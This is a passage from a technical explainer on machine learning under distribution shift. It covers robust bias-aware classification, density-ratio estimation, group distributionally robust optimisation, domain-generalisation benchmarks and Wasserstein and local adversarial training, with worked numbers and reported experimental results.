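Where source examples are scarce, importance weighting gives each one more influence, while the robust classifier becomes less confident. The logistic regression in the first section gave a probability of 99.995% at x = 5, far outside its training data. If the source were a hundredth as dense as the target there, the robust formula with the same θ would give 52%.

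Scaling the log-odds by a positive number never changes which label is most probable, so someone who needs only a best guess benefits only if training finds a better θ. Systems that use the probability itself benefit more directly, such as a car that slows down when its detector gives no label a high probability.

### Training without target labels

The best θ minimises the expected log loss on the target, but nobody has labels for the target. Liu and Ziebart got around this by working with the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ. For a single case, the gradient of ln p(y | x) is

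(P_S(x) / P_T(x)) × (φ(x, y) − the predictor's average of φ at x)

Averaging this over the target multiplies it by P_T(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the source. The whole gradient is therefore the source average of φ with the true labels minus the source average of φ with labels drawn from the predictor, and labelled source data are enough to estimate both.

Training starts with θ at zero. At each step, the algorithm computes the predictor's probabilities for the source examples, compares the two averages and adjusts θ to bring them closer. The problem is convex, so these steps lead to the best θ even though the algorithm never computes the target loss. Each source example counts once in the averages, so no single example can dominate them as it can in importance weighting. The algorithm still needs the density ratio at each source example.

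### A limit on the target loss

The classifier's own uncertainty limits its loss. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, proved that

expected log loss on the target ≤ the predictor's entropy, averaged over the target inputs

Computing the right-hand side requires the target inputs but no target labels. As in the label game, if the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints, the loss cannot exceed the value of the game, which for log loss is the maximised entropy. When the constraints hold exactly, the two sides are equal, for the same reason that every permitted distribution gave the shop forecaster the same loss.

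Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart allow the adversary a margin of λ on each average, as in the label game, to make the condition on the true label probabilities realistic for finite samples. If the margins are wide enough to cover the sampling errors with probability 1 − α, the bound holds with at least that probability. Their experiments used a separate 95% confidence interval for each feature. With many features, the chance that every interval contains its true value may be well below 95%.

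The bound also covers only the average over the target. A model can satisfy it and still be confidently wrong about a few cases.

### Four datasets

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four public datasets with two labels each. For each dataset they drew 50 random pairs of samples, with a biased sample as the source and an unbiased one as the target. They measured log loss with logarithms to base 2, so a predictor that always answers 50–50 scores 1. NeurIPS's published reviews of *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* include the authors' reply, which gives these averages:

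| Dataset | Question | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Is it poisonous? | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | Is it acceptable? | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Has X won? | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | Is it recommended? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

A model that always gave the true label a probability of 7% would have a loss of 3.90. On the first three datasets, both older methods did worse than a coin toss, while the robust classifier did slightly or moderately better than one. On the nursery data, the older methods did better than the robust classifier. Liu and Ziebart explain that the assumptions built into logistic regression happened to hold across both samples of that data, so the robust classifier's caution only reduced its accuracy.

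One reviewer objected that the robust classifier was usually only slightly better than a uniform guess, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the tasks too hard. The authors replied that even a small gain over "I don't know" is difficult on such tasks, and that real systems need predictors that give this answer when appropriate. They also pointed out that they had chosen the best regularisation for the other methods, which a user without target labels could not do. The reply is reasonable, but with losses of 0.95 and 0.97, the classifier had learned almost nothing useful about mushrooms or tic-tac-toe. Its advantage on those tasks was that it avoided large losses.

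### Deciding which features carry over

Caution is a more serious problem when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an input has 100 independent measurements, and each value is 5% less common in the source than in the target. The ratio for the whole input is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.006. Log-odds of 2 shrink to 0.012, and the probability falls from 88% to 50.3%, although no single measurement is unusual. By 2017, Liu and Ziebart had acknowledged that their classifier could become nearly uniform, and therefore uninformative, on such data.

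Adding features to φ can help because it constrains the adversary more. In a two-dimensional example from 2014, adding squares and products of the inputs made the classifier more certain where the two populations overlapped. But the adversary still doesn't have to preserve any pattern in regions that the source barely covers. To make confident predictions there, the modeller has to assume that some patterns continue.

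Liu and Ziebart express such assumptions through a generalisation distribution, P_G, the population for which the modeller trusts the source averages to remain informative. The method reweights the source averages to P_G and requires the adversary to match them there. The ratio in the exponent becomes P_G(x) / P_T(x). If P_G is the source, this is the original robust classifier. If P_G is the target, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the method becomes importance weighting, as they had proved in 2014. Importance weighting is therefore at the opposite extreme of the family from the original robust classifier, because it assumes that the reweighted source averages hold across the whole target, however few examples support them.

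In a simulation with 5% of labels wrong, widening P_G in steps from the source to the target first improved the log loss on the target, then worsened it when P_G reached the target. The best P_G therefore lay between the source and the target. Finding it requires knowledge that can't be obtained from unlabelled data.

Each group of inputs, called a feature view, can also have its own assumption. A feature that depends on only one of the 100 measurements can use the ratio for that measurement alone, which is 0.95 in the example. If that feature supplied all the log-odds, the probability would be 87% instead of 50.3%.

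One experiment used documents in six categories, each available in several languages. In one task, the classifiers learned from the English and French versions and were tested on the German and French versions, so the French view stayed the same while the other changed completely. A uniform guess has a log loss of 2.58. The original robust classifier scored 2.44, and the version with views scored 1.88. Logistic regression scored 11.04 and importance weighting 10.39, which shows how heavily log loss penalises confident mistakes.

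The same paper replaced log loss with zero-one loss. On four datasets, with 100 training examples in each trial, the robust zero-one classifier had accuracies of 83.4%, 82.3%, 54.7% and 75.7%. The ordinary adversarial classifier from the previous section, which ignores the shift, had accuracies of 82.0%, 80.5%, 53.5% and 71.1%. The gains are small except on the last dataset, which contains spam.

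### Weighting both samples

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that importance weighting and the robust classifier can each fail when the source and target densities differ greatly. Importance weighting fails where the target is much denser than the source, because the weights become huge. The robust classifier multiplies its log-odds by the ratio of source to target density, so it becomes overconfident where the source is much denser. At a ratio of 5, log-odds of 2 become 10, a probability of 99.995%.

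Their method divides the correction between the two samples. It gives each training example a weight β(x) and scales the log-odds at each target input by α(x):

β(x) = min(P_T(x) / P_S(x), C)

α(x) = min(C × P_S(x) / P_T(x), 1)

The cap C limits the weights. If the target is 20 times as dense as the source at some input and C is 10, training examples there get a weight of 10 instead of 20. The log-odds of predictions there are also halved, so a predicted probability of 88% becomes 73%. The factor α never exceeds 1, so the correction cannot increase confidence.

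A lower cap makes the estimated averages more reliable, but the classifier then makes confident predictions over a smaller region. If the largest ratio anywhere is 20, halving the cap from 20 to 10 improves the error bound as much as quadrupling the number of training examples.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared seven methods in 21 scenarios, using 100 random splits of the data for each. One of their two versions of double-weighting had the lowest average error rate, or tied for it, in 17 scenarios. The largest gains came from newsgroup posts, where the training and test posts dated from different periods. Double-weighting had an error rate of 11% when separating posts about computing from general discussion, against 37% for importance weighting and 40% for the robust classifier. Every older method was wrong at least a third of the time on the newsgroup tasks. Some of the gap may therefore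 come from how those methods handled 1,000 features with only 1,000 training examples, rather than from the difference between training and test posts.

In the same results, the robust classifier had a lower error rate than importance weighting, the other older approach, in 11 scenarios and a higher one in eight. This fits the earlier point that the robust classifier mainly affects confidence, which error rates do not measure.

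### Predicting quantities and flying safely

*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) extends the game to numerical predictions. The modeller first states a base distribution, such as a broad bell curve, to describe what to expect without any data. The prediction is a bell curve too, and its variance depends on r, the source density divided by the target density:

variance = 1 / (2rθ + 1/σ₀²)

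Here σ₀ is the base distribution's standard deviation and θ is a positive number learned from the data. If σ₀ is 1 and θ is 12, the standard deviation is 0.2 where r is 1, 0.54 where r is 0.1, and 1 where the source has no data.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, used a deep-network version to let a simulated drone learn to land quickly. Air pushes back on a drone near the ground in ways that are hard to model, and the drone can collect data about fast landings only by making them. Each new attempt therefore involves a covariate shift from the states the drone has already visited to those on the proposed path.

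Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate paths. For each one, it predicts the unknown force along the path and uses the largest predicted standard deviation to estimate the possible error. It then works out how far the drone might stray and discards the path if the drone could hit the ground too fast. The drone flies the quickest remaining path, and the algorithm adds the new data to the training set and repeats. In simulations the drone landed faster over successive rounds without crashing, and the algorithm learned in the same way to swing a pendulum more widely in an unknown wind. The method outperformed one based on Gaussian processes, a standard tool for estimating uncertainty that the researchers found hard to tune.

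Here the designer chooses the target distribution, which is unusual. Liu, Shi and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to W, the largest value of target density divided by source density. Keeping each new path close to earlier ones keeps W small. The algorithm multiplies the largest standard deviation on the path by a constant (0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone) rather than using this bound directly. A normally distributed error stays within one standard deviation only 68% of the time, so the successful runs are weaker evidence of safety than the theorem might suggest. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) builds the same kind of regression into a planner that designs its own paths.

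### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning creates a covariate shift on purpose. The algorithm usually requests labels for the examples whose predictions are least certain, so the labelled examples no longer represent the whole collection. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart illustrate how this can go wrong with a case in which the first label is a plus and the second, which is noisy, is a star. A logistic regression model places a boundary between the two points, and the algorithm then requests labels near that false boundary instead of in distant regions, where the model's predictions are confident but wrong.

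The robust classifier treats the labelled examples as the source and the whole collection as the target. Its predictions stay uncertain in regions without labels, so the algorithm selects examples from those regions for labelling. Labels that reduce this uncertainty also lower the entropy bound on the classifier's loss, which supports the strategy.

The researchers tested the idea on four small datasets, with 30 random splits of each and up to 20 labels. On two of them, ordinary active learning had a higher log loss at every step than labelling random examples. The robust version did about as well as the other methods or better throughout. The datasets had only four to eight features, and the researchers reduced that number further for two of them before estimating densities. In slides from January 2017, Ziebart still listed effective active learning in high dimensions as an open question.

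### Flagging ambiguous cases

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a related aim they call inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system detects when its training data do not determine the answer and asks a person. They retell a parable about an army classifier trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the classifier learned to classify by brightness. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for help.

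One approach is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and answers only when they all agree. In the tank example, one hypothesis would classify by tank type and another by brightness. They disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would ask for a label. Taylor's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes the method as a game in which the learner may decline to answer, but not too often, and loses if it ever gives an answer too far from the truth.

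The robust classifier instead measures how common an input is in the source relative to the target. Whether it would flag the sunny American tank as unfamiliar depends on the density estimate. If the estimate were based mainly on brightness, the picture would count as familiar, since many training pictures were sunny, and the classifier would be confidently wrong. An estimate that captured the combination of sunshine and tank type would reveal the gap in the training data. The classifier can also be too cautious, because it makes an uncertain prediction for an unfamiliar input even when every plausible hypothesis gives the same answer.

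Taylor and colleagues want systems that eventually make no significant mistakes, which an average bound on log loss cannot guarantee. KWIK learning can, but efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and one hypothesis in the set must be correct. The robust classifier does not need a correct hypothesis in this sense, but it depends on the covariate shift assumption and a good density ratio.

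### Estimating the density ratio

Estimating densities for images or text is difficult, so a common shortcut is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a 10% chance of coming from the source, the source/target density ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built this shortcut into a deep network in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*. They trained two parts together, one to classify images and one to estimate the ratio. On three image collections, the network's stated probabilities matched its accuracy better than those of ERM or of temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts the confidence of all predictions by one factor. They also used the probabilities for self-training, in which a model labels target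 images itself and learns from the labels it is most confident about. This improved results on hard examples by 6%.

When the two parts are trained together, the second part also learns from the classification loss, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, its outputs are no longer true density ratios. The entropy bound therefore does not apply to them, and the evidence for this version comes from experiments.

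Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart explain how errors in the ratio affect the original classifier. If the estimated source density is concentrated too tightly around the training examples, predictions elsewhere become needlessly uncertain. If the density is spread too widely, predictions become confident without evidence and the bound is unlikely to hold. If the estimated target density is wrong, the bound applies to a different population.

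Liu and Ziebart's 2017 spam experiment probably shows such a failure. The original robust classifier had a log loss of 1.80, although the task has only two labels and a 50–50 guess scores at most 1. The predictor's entropy also cannot exceed 1, so the loss broke the bound and at least one of the bound's conditions must have failed. The ratios are a likely cause, because the researchers estimated them from small samples with a simple model. The version with feature views had a log loss of 0.85.

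Recent research on estimated ratios has concentrated on importance weighting. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies a method that fits a rough model of the labels, then uses it to cancel the main error caused by a poor ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates ratios without assuming, as much earlier theory does, that they are bounded or known exactly. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* develops guarantees for when a learned ratio replaces the true one. Liu and Ziebart expected in 2014 that better ratio estimation would also benefit their classifier.

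### When the labelling rule changes

Even a perfect density ratio does not protect against concept shift, such as a bank's new definition of fraud. Suppose a common type of transaction that used to be legitimate now counts as fraudulent. These transactions are as frequent as before, so their source/target ratio is 1 and the classifier still predicts the old label with full confidence. The entropy bound also fails, because the adversary had to match averages that no longer hold.

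The bank cannot detect such a change from unlabelled target data, because the inputs look the same under both rules. It would have to label some recent transactions and compare the labels with the model's predictions. If the loss on these transactions were clearly higher than the classifier's entropy on them, the bank would know that some assumption had failed, but would still have to find out whether the cause was the labelling rule or the density ratio.

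## Training against reweighted versions of the data

To train the robust bias-aware classifier, the modeller must know the target population or at least have unlabelled examples from it. Often neither is available. For example, a company that sells one detector to many buyers does not know how much each will drive at night. Distributionally robust learning therefore lets the adversary choose the population by making some training cases more common and others rarer. The modeller limits how far the result may depart from the training distribution.

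### A budget for changing the weights

Let r(x, y) be a density ratio with the adversary's distribution Q on top and the training distribution P below. The ratios act as weights on the training cases, so none may be negative and their average under P must be 1. The modeller picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and requires

E_P[f(r)] ≤ ρ

The left-hand side is called an f-divergence. It is zero when every weight is 1, and ρ is the adversary's budget. Two choices of f are common:

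| Divergence | f(r) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (Pearson) | (r − 1)² | the variance of the weights |
| Kullback–Leibler | r ln r | the average of ln r over cases drawn from Q |

The chi-square divergence penalises large weights more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. A case with a weight of 10 adds 81 to the chi-square sum but 23 to the Kullback–Leibler sum, so an adversary limited by Kullback–Leibler can concentrate on fewer cases. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing between the two based on how concentrated the expected shift is.

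In both versions the adversary's best reply gives more weight to cases with higher losses. Under Kullback–Leibler the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ is the number that uses up the budget exactly. Under chi-square, as long as no weight would become negative, it is

r = 1 + √ρ × (ℓ − average loss) / (standard deviation of the losses)

and the adversarial risk is the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation. If four training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 and ρ is 0.25, their weights become 0.69, 0.69, 0.76 and 1.86, and the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The learner takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, recomputes the weights and repeats.

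### Why the ranking of classifiers stays the same

Hu and colleagues proved that training against reweighted versions of the data is not a way to find classifiers that withstand a change of conditions when performance is measured by error rate.

Under zero-one loss every mistake has the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by preferring one mistake to another. Because f is convex, spreading the weight evenly over the mistakes is also the cheapest option. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct predictions, and the only fact about the model that affects them is its error rate e. For the chi-square divergence, the standard deviation of the loss is √(e(1 − e)), which gives

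adversarial risk = e + √(ρe(1 − e))

With ρ = 0.25 the figures are:

| Ordinary error | Weight on mistakes | Weight on correct predictions | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

The adversarial error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 1, after which it no longer distinguishes between models. Hu and colleagues proved the same for every f-divergence, any two models, and both the true distribution and a finite training set. If the lowest achievable adversarial error rate is below 1, a model that achieves it also minimises the ordinary error rate. Using the adversarial error rate to choose a regularisation strength would therefore lead to the same choice as using the ordinary one.

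Models A and B from the first section illustrate the problem. A is wrong on 60% of night images and B on 20%, but A has the lower overall error rate because only 5% of images are taken at night. At ρ = 0.25, A's adversarial risk is 21% and B's is 29%, so training still selects A. This adversary's reweighting doesn't depend on whether an image was taken at night, so it can raise the share of B's scattered daytime mistakes as easily as that of A's mistakes at night.

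### What happens with surrogate losses

Training normally uses a surrogate such as log loss, which varies from one mistake to the next, so the theorem about zero-one loss does not apply. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for surrogate losses.

Assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, a differentiable f and a Fisher-consistent loss of a common type that treats all classes alike. The robust classifier then predicts the most probable label under the training distribution, at least for every input to which the adversary gives any weight. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this covers every input. Suppose, for example, that a photograph shows a pedestrian with probability 60%, but the trained model predicts "post". The adversary must have weighted the "post" cases heavily enough to make them more common. But the model has a lower loss on the label it predicts,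 so the adversary could do more damage by moving some weight back to "pedestrian". This needs no extra budget, because it brings the weights closer together. The original weights were therefore not the adversary's best choice.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because covariate shift does not harm a fully flexible model with unlimited data.

The other result covers finite data and any model with a single numerical output, including a deep network for two classes. Every stationary point of the robust training problem (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss. Its slope is the original loss's slope times the adversary's weight, which never falls as the loss rises. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the two problems share a global optimum. Under a mild condition, which always holds for Kullback–Leibler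 divergence, making a convex surrogate steeper keeps it convex and Fisher consistent.

In classification, robust training is then ordinary training with a loss that reacts more strongly to outliers. A mislabelled example has a high loss, so it gets more weight. With a limited model, the decision boundary may differ from the one ERM finds, but nothing ensures that the new boundary makes fewer mistakes after a shift. When the model predicts quantities, the same loss can be used to train it and to judge it in use, so robust training can protect against a shift. Hu and colleagues still warn users to check such data for outliers first.

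### Letting only the groups vary

Their proofs all depend on the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. The remedy is to sort the training cases into groups and let only the groups' shares change, while cases within a group keep their relative frequencies. The groups might be class labels, subtypes of a disease, or the times and places at which people collected the data. For the chi-square divergence and a modest ρ,

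adversarial risk = ordinary risk + √ρ × the standard deviation of risk across groups

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. If day and night are the groups and ρ is again 0.25, model A's adversarial risk is 13.7% and model B's is 13.3%, so the learner now selects B. The adversary has raised the share of night images from 5% to about 16%.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with class labels as groups. They measured worst-case error, meaning the error rate after the most harmful change in the groups' shares within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5. The group version had the lowest worst-case error on seven datasets. On census data about incomes, for example, it reduced that error from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The unrestricted version had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets and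 a higher worst-case error on five. These tests favour the group version because they simulate the shift it trains against. Even so, in a letter-recognition task with individual letters as groups, the group version almost doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while reducing the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0%.

Someone still has to choose the limit ρ. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) object in *Structured Credal Learning* that such limits often have to be set by hand and produce worst cases with little meaning. They replace the limit with a finite list of plausible "worlds", each pairing a distribution of inputs with a rule for labelling them. Inputs from three hospitals and labelling rules from two doctors would give six worlds. The adversary may mix these in any proportions, but it can always cause the highest loss with a single world, so the learner only has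 to compare six losses.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also drop the budget. Their adversary may choose any mixture of known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the learner minimises

max over groups g of the average loss in g

Switching to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually. At each step it draws examples from a group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times their loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on θ, scaled by the group's weight. A group whose loss stays high gains weight until the model improves on it. The algorithm takes less than 5% more time than ordinary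 training, and for convex losses the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The researchers chose tasks with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a network can score well from the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

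| Dataset and training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group training | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
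| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group training made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Large networks can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once they do, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group left to emphasise. The network has memorised the rare cases instead of learning a rule that covers them, so the failures appear only on new images.

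Strong regularisation prevents this memorising. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. The network could then no longer fit every training example. Under ERM, the errors fell in the rare group, where training accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 35.7%, while group training kept the worst group at 97.5%. Overfitting was still worse in small groups, so the researchers added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

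Sampling all groups equally often is simpler than group training and achieved much of the same gain on images. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group training. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group training scored 77.7%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain mathematically why the standard settings fail in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. When a linear model with more parameters than training examples is trained with squared error, each gradient step changes θ by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights affect how far θ moves along each input but cannot add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable from the starting θ fits every example, so any weighting that drives the training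 error to zero ends at the same θ as ERM. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), where ERM, importance weighting and group training all converged to the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide networks, provided that the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. For squared error, they also show that regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to reduce training performance significantly, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

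Group weighting has since been used to train language models to reason. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them and shifts weight towards the persistently hard ones. Compared with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the method increased the share of problems that Qwen3-Base models solved at least once in eight attempts by up to 13.13%. The groups change as the model improves, so the weighting works more as a curriculum than as protection against a future population.

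### Comparisons with plain ERM

Group training protects against new mixtures of the groups in the training data, but many users face a kind of data that was not in training at all, such as images from a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed for this situation (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). In one of its seven datasets, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classify sketches. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, training 45,900 networks in total and giving every method the same architectures and amount of tuning.

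Average accuracy on the unseen domains was 67.0% for ERM, 65.5% for group training and 67.2% for the best method. No method beat ERM by more than a point under any of the three procedures used to select the final models. Most of group training's deficit came from the large DomainNet dataset, where it scored 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Their averages across the other six datasets differed by less than half a point. Sketches are not a mixture of photographs and cartoons, so the target lay outside the uncertainty set and group training's guarantee did not apply. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to larger networks, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, but they do not claim that the alternatives can never do better.

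Later work has mostly confirmed the finding for unseen domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews several such comparisons and cites a better-tuned version of ERM that outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. However, it also finds that when the labelling rule differs between domains, ERM on the pooled data is provably not the best choice, and a model given each input's domain can do better.

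Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine types of data such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, although they did not test group reweighting. Their results vary more than this conclusion suggests. The best method on each task beat ERM by one point at judging sentiment, five points at recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound, and eight points at diagnosing faults in motors. But the method that did best on the kitchen videos did worst on motors, where it scored below ERM. The best score on motors was 78.2%, far below the 99.9% that a network reached when trained on the target domain.

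When the modeller knows the relevant groups, group methods can have a large advantage over methods that don't use them. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on income data with a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for robust training without groups and 56% for group training.

Group labels may not be essential. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) presents a method that can estimate the groups. Across five tabular datasets, its average worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones. Ordinary group training with true groups reached 71.8%, but the results are not directly comparable because the new method starts from a pretrained model.

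Reweighting groups can fail even when the groups are well chosen, because the data within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that changing the distribution of images within CelebA's minority group lowered one leading method's worst-group accuracy by about 34.7%. The income study also tested an adversary that can alter each group's contents as well as its share of the data. Training against this adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 61%.

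Robust training loses some accuracy when the data do not shift. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), a study of ways to combine several models, compares ERM with distributionally robust optimisation as the simulated shift grows. ERM was more accurate without a shift, at 78.5% against 77.5%, but less accurate under the largest shift, at 67.1% against 69.9%. The robust method was slightly ahead even at the smallest shift tested, so the one-point loss without a shift would be worth accepting for anyone who expects conditions to change.

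### Moving data instead of reweighting it

Reweighting the training data cannot add new examples. If every photograph in a collection shows daylight, so does every photograph in a reweighted version. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses an uncertainty set that includes distributions with new inputs. The paper compares distributions using the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q), which is the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn P into Q. This distance is infinite if any labels must change.

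The adversary may choose any Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ. This limits the average cost of the moves, so the adversary can move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest alone. For deep networks, finding the worst Q for a given ρ is intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a price γ per unit of cost, which splits the problem into a separate one for each example:

s(x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² }

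Training minimises the average of s. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit that an input moves in some direction, and γ is 4. The adversary moves the input by 0.25, which adds 0.5 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.25. At γ = 8 it moves the input half as far. A higher γ therefore gives less robustness, and the user learns which ρ a given γ corresponds to only after training.

The method is efficient if the loss is smooth in the input, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. When γ is at least L, subtracting the squared-distance penalty cancels any upward curve in the loss. The expression in braces then has a single peak, and a few gradient steps come close to it. Most networks use ReLUs, units whose slope jumps at zero, so no finite L exists and finding the worst input becomes NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues replace them with a smooth alternative, the exponential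 linear unit. For each training example, their algorithm searches for the worst x′ and then updates θ as if x′ were the example, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

The penalty form also gives a bound on the adversarial risk. By the definition of s, moving an input to x′ produces a loss of at most s(x, y) plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over all moves gives, with high probability and for every ρ at once,

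worst expected loss within distance ρ of P ≤ γρ + the training average of s + an error term

The error term accounts for the difference between the training sample and P. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the richness of the model class. Sinha and colleagues warn that it may make the bound too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their graphs comparing the bound with measured losses. Without it, the bound was nearly exact around the value of ρ achieved in training.

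On handwritten digits, every method they compared classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under small attacks, their method made fewer errors than ERM and three other forms of adversarial training. Under large attacks, it did worse than its rivals. Protection against large attacks requires a low γ, but the inner problem may then have many peaks, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

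## Training against small changes to each input

Sinha and colleagues limited the average distance that inputs could move, so their adversary could move a few of them a long way. A more common rule gives every input the same fixed limit, ε, and lets the adversary make the most damaging change within it. Uesato and colleagues call the resulting quantity the local adversarial risk:

L(θ) = E_P[ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) ]

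The inner maximum is the highest loss near one case, and the expectation averages these maxima over all cases. For images, researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any coordinate (the l∞ distance). A limit of 8/255 lets the adversary change every colour value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### A substitute for the true worst case

A cautious designer would want to know the highest loss on any input that could occur, but Uesato and colleagues explain why nobody can compute it. The number of inputs to check grows exponentially with their dimension, and the search would need the right label for each one, which is what the model is supposed to learn. Searching only close to labelled examples removes the need for new labels, because a small enough change leaves the label as it was. It also makes the search more manageable, since standard optimisation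 methods can look for high losses nearby. However, the local adversarial risk cannot exceed the true worst-case loss, so a model with a low local risk may still fail badly on inputs far from every example.

This only works if ε is too small to change the right answer. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an adversary with a limit above 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier paper still reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, after testing only a weak attack.

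### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why invisible changes can matter so much. It computes a score w·x and predicts "pedestrian" if the score is positive. Its margin on an example is the score if the true label is "pedestrian" and minus the score otherwise, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. An adversary that may change each coordinate by up to ε does best to use the full ε on every coordinate, always in the direction that lowers the margin:

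worst margin = margin − ε × Σ|w_i|

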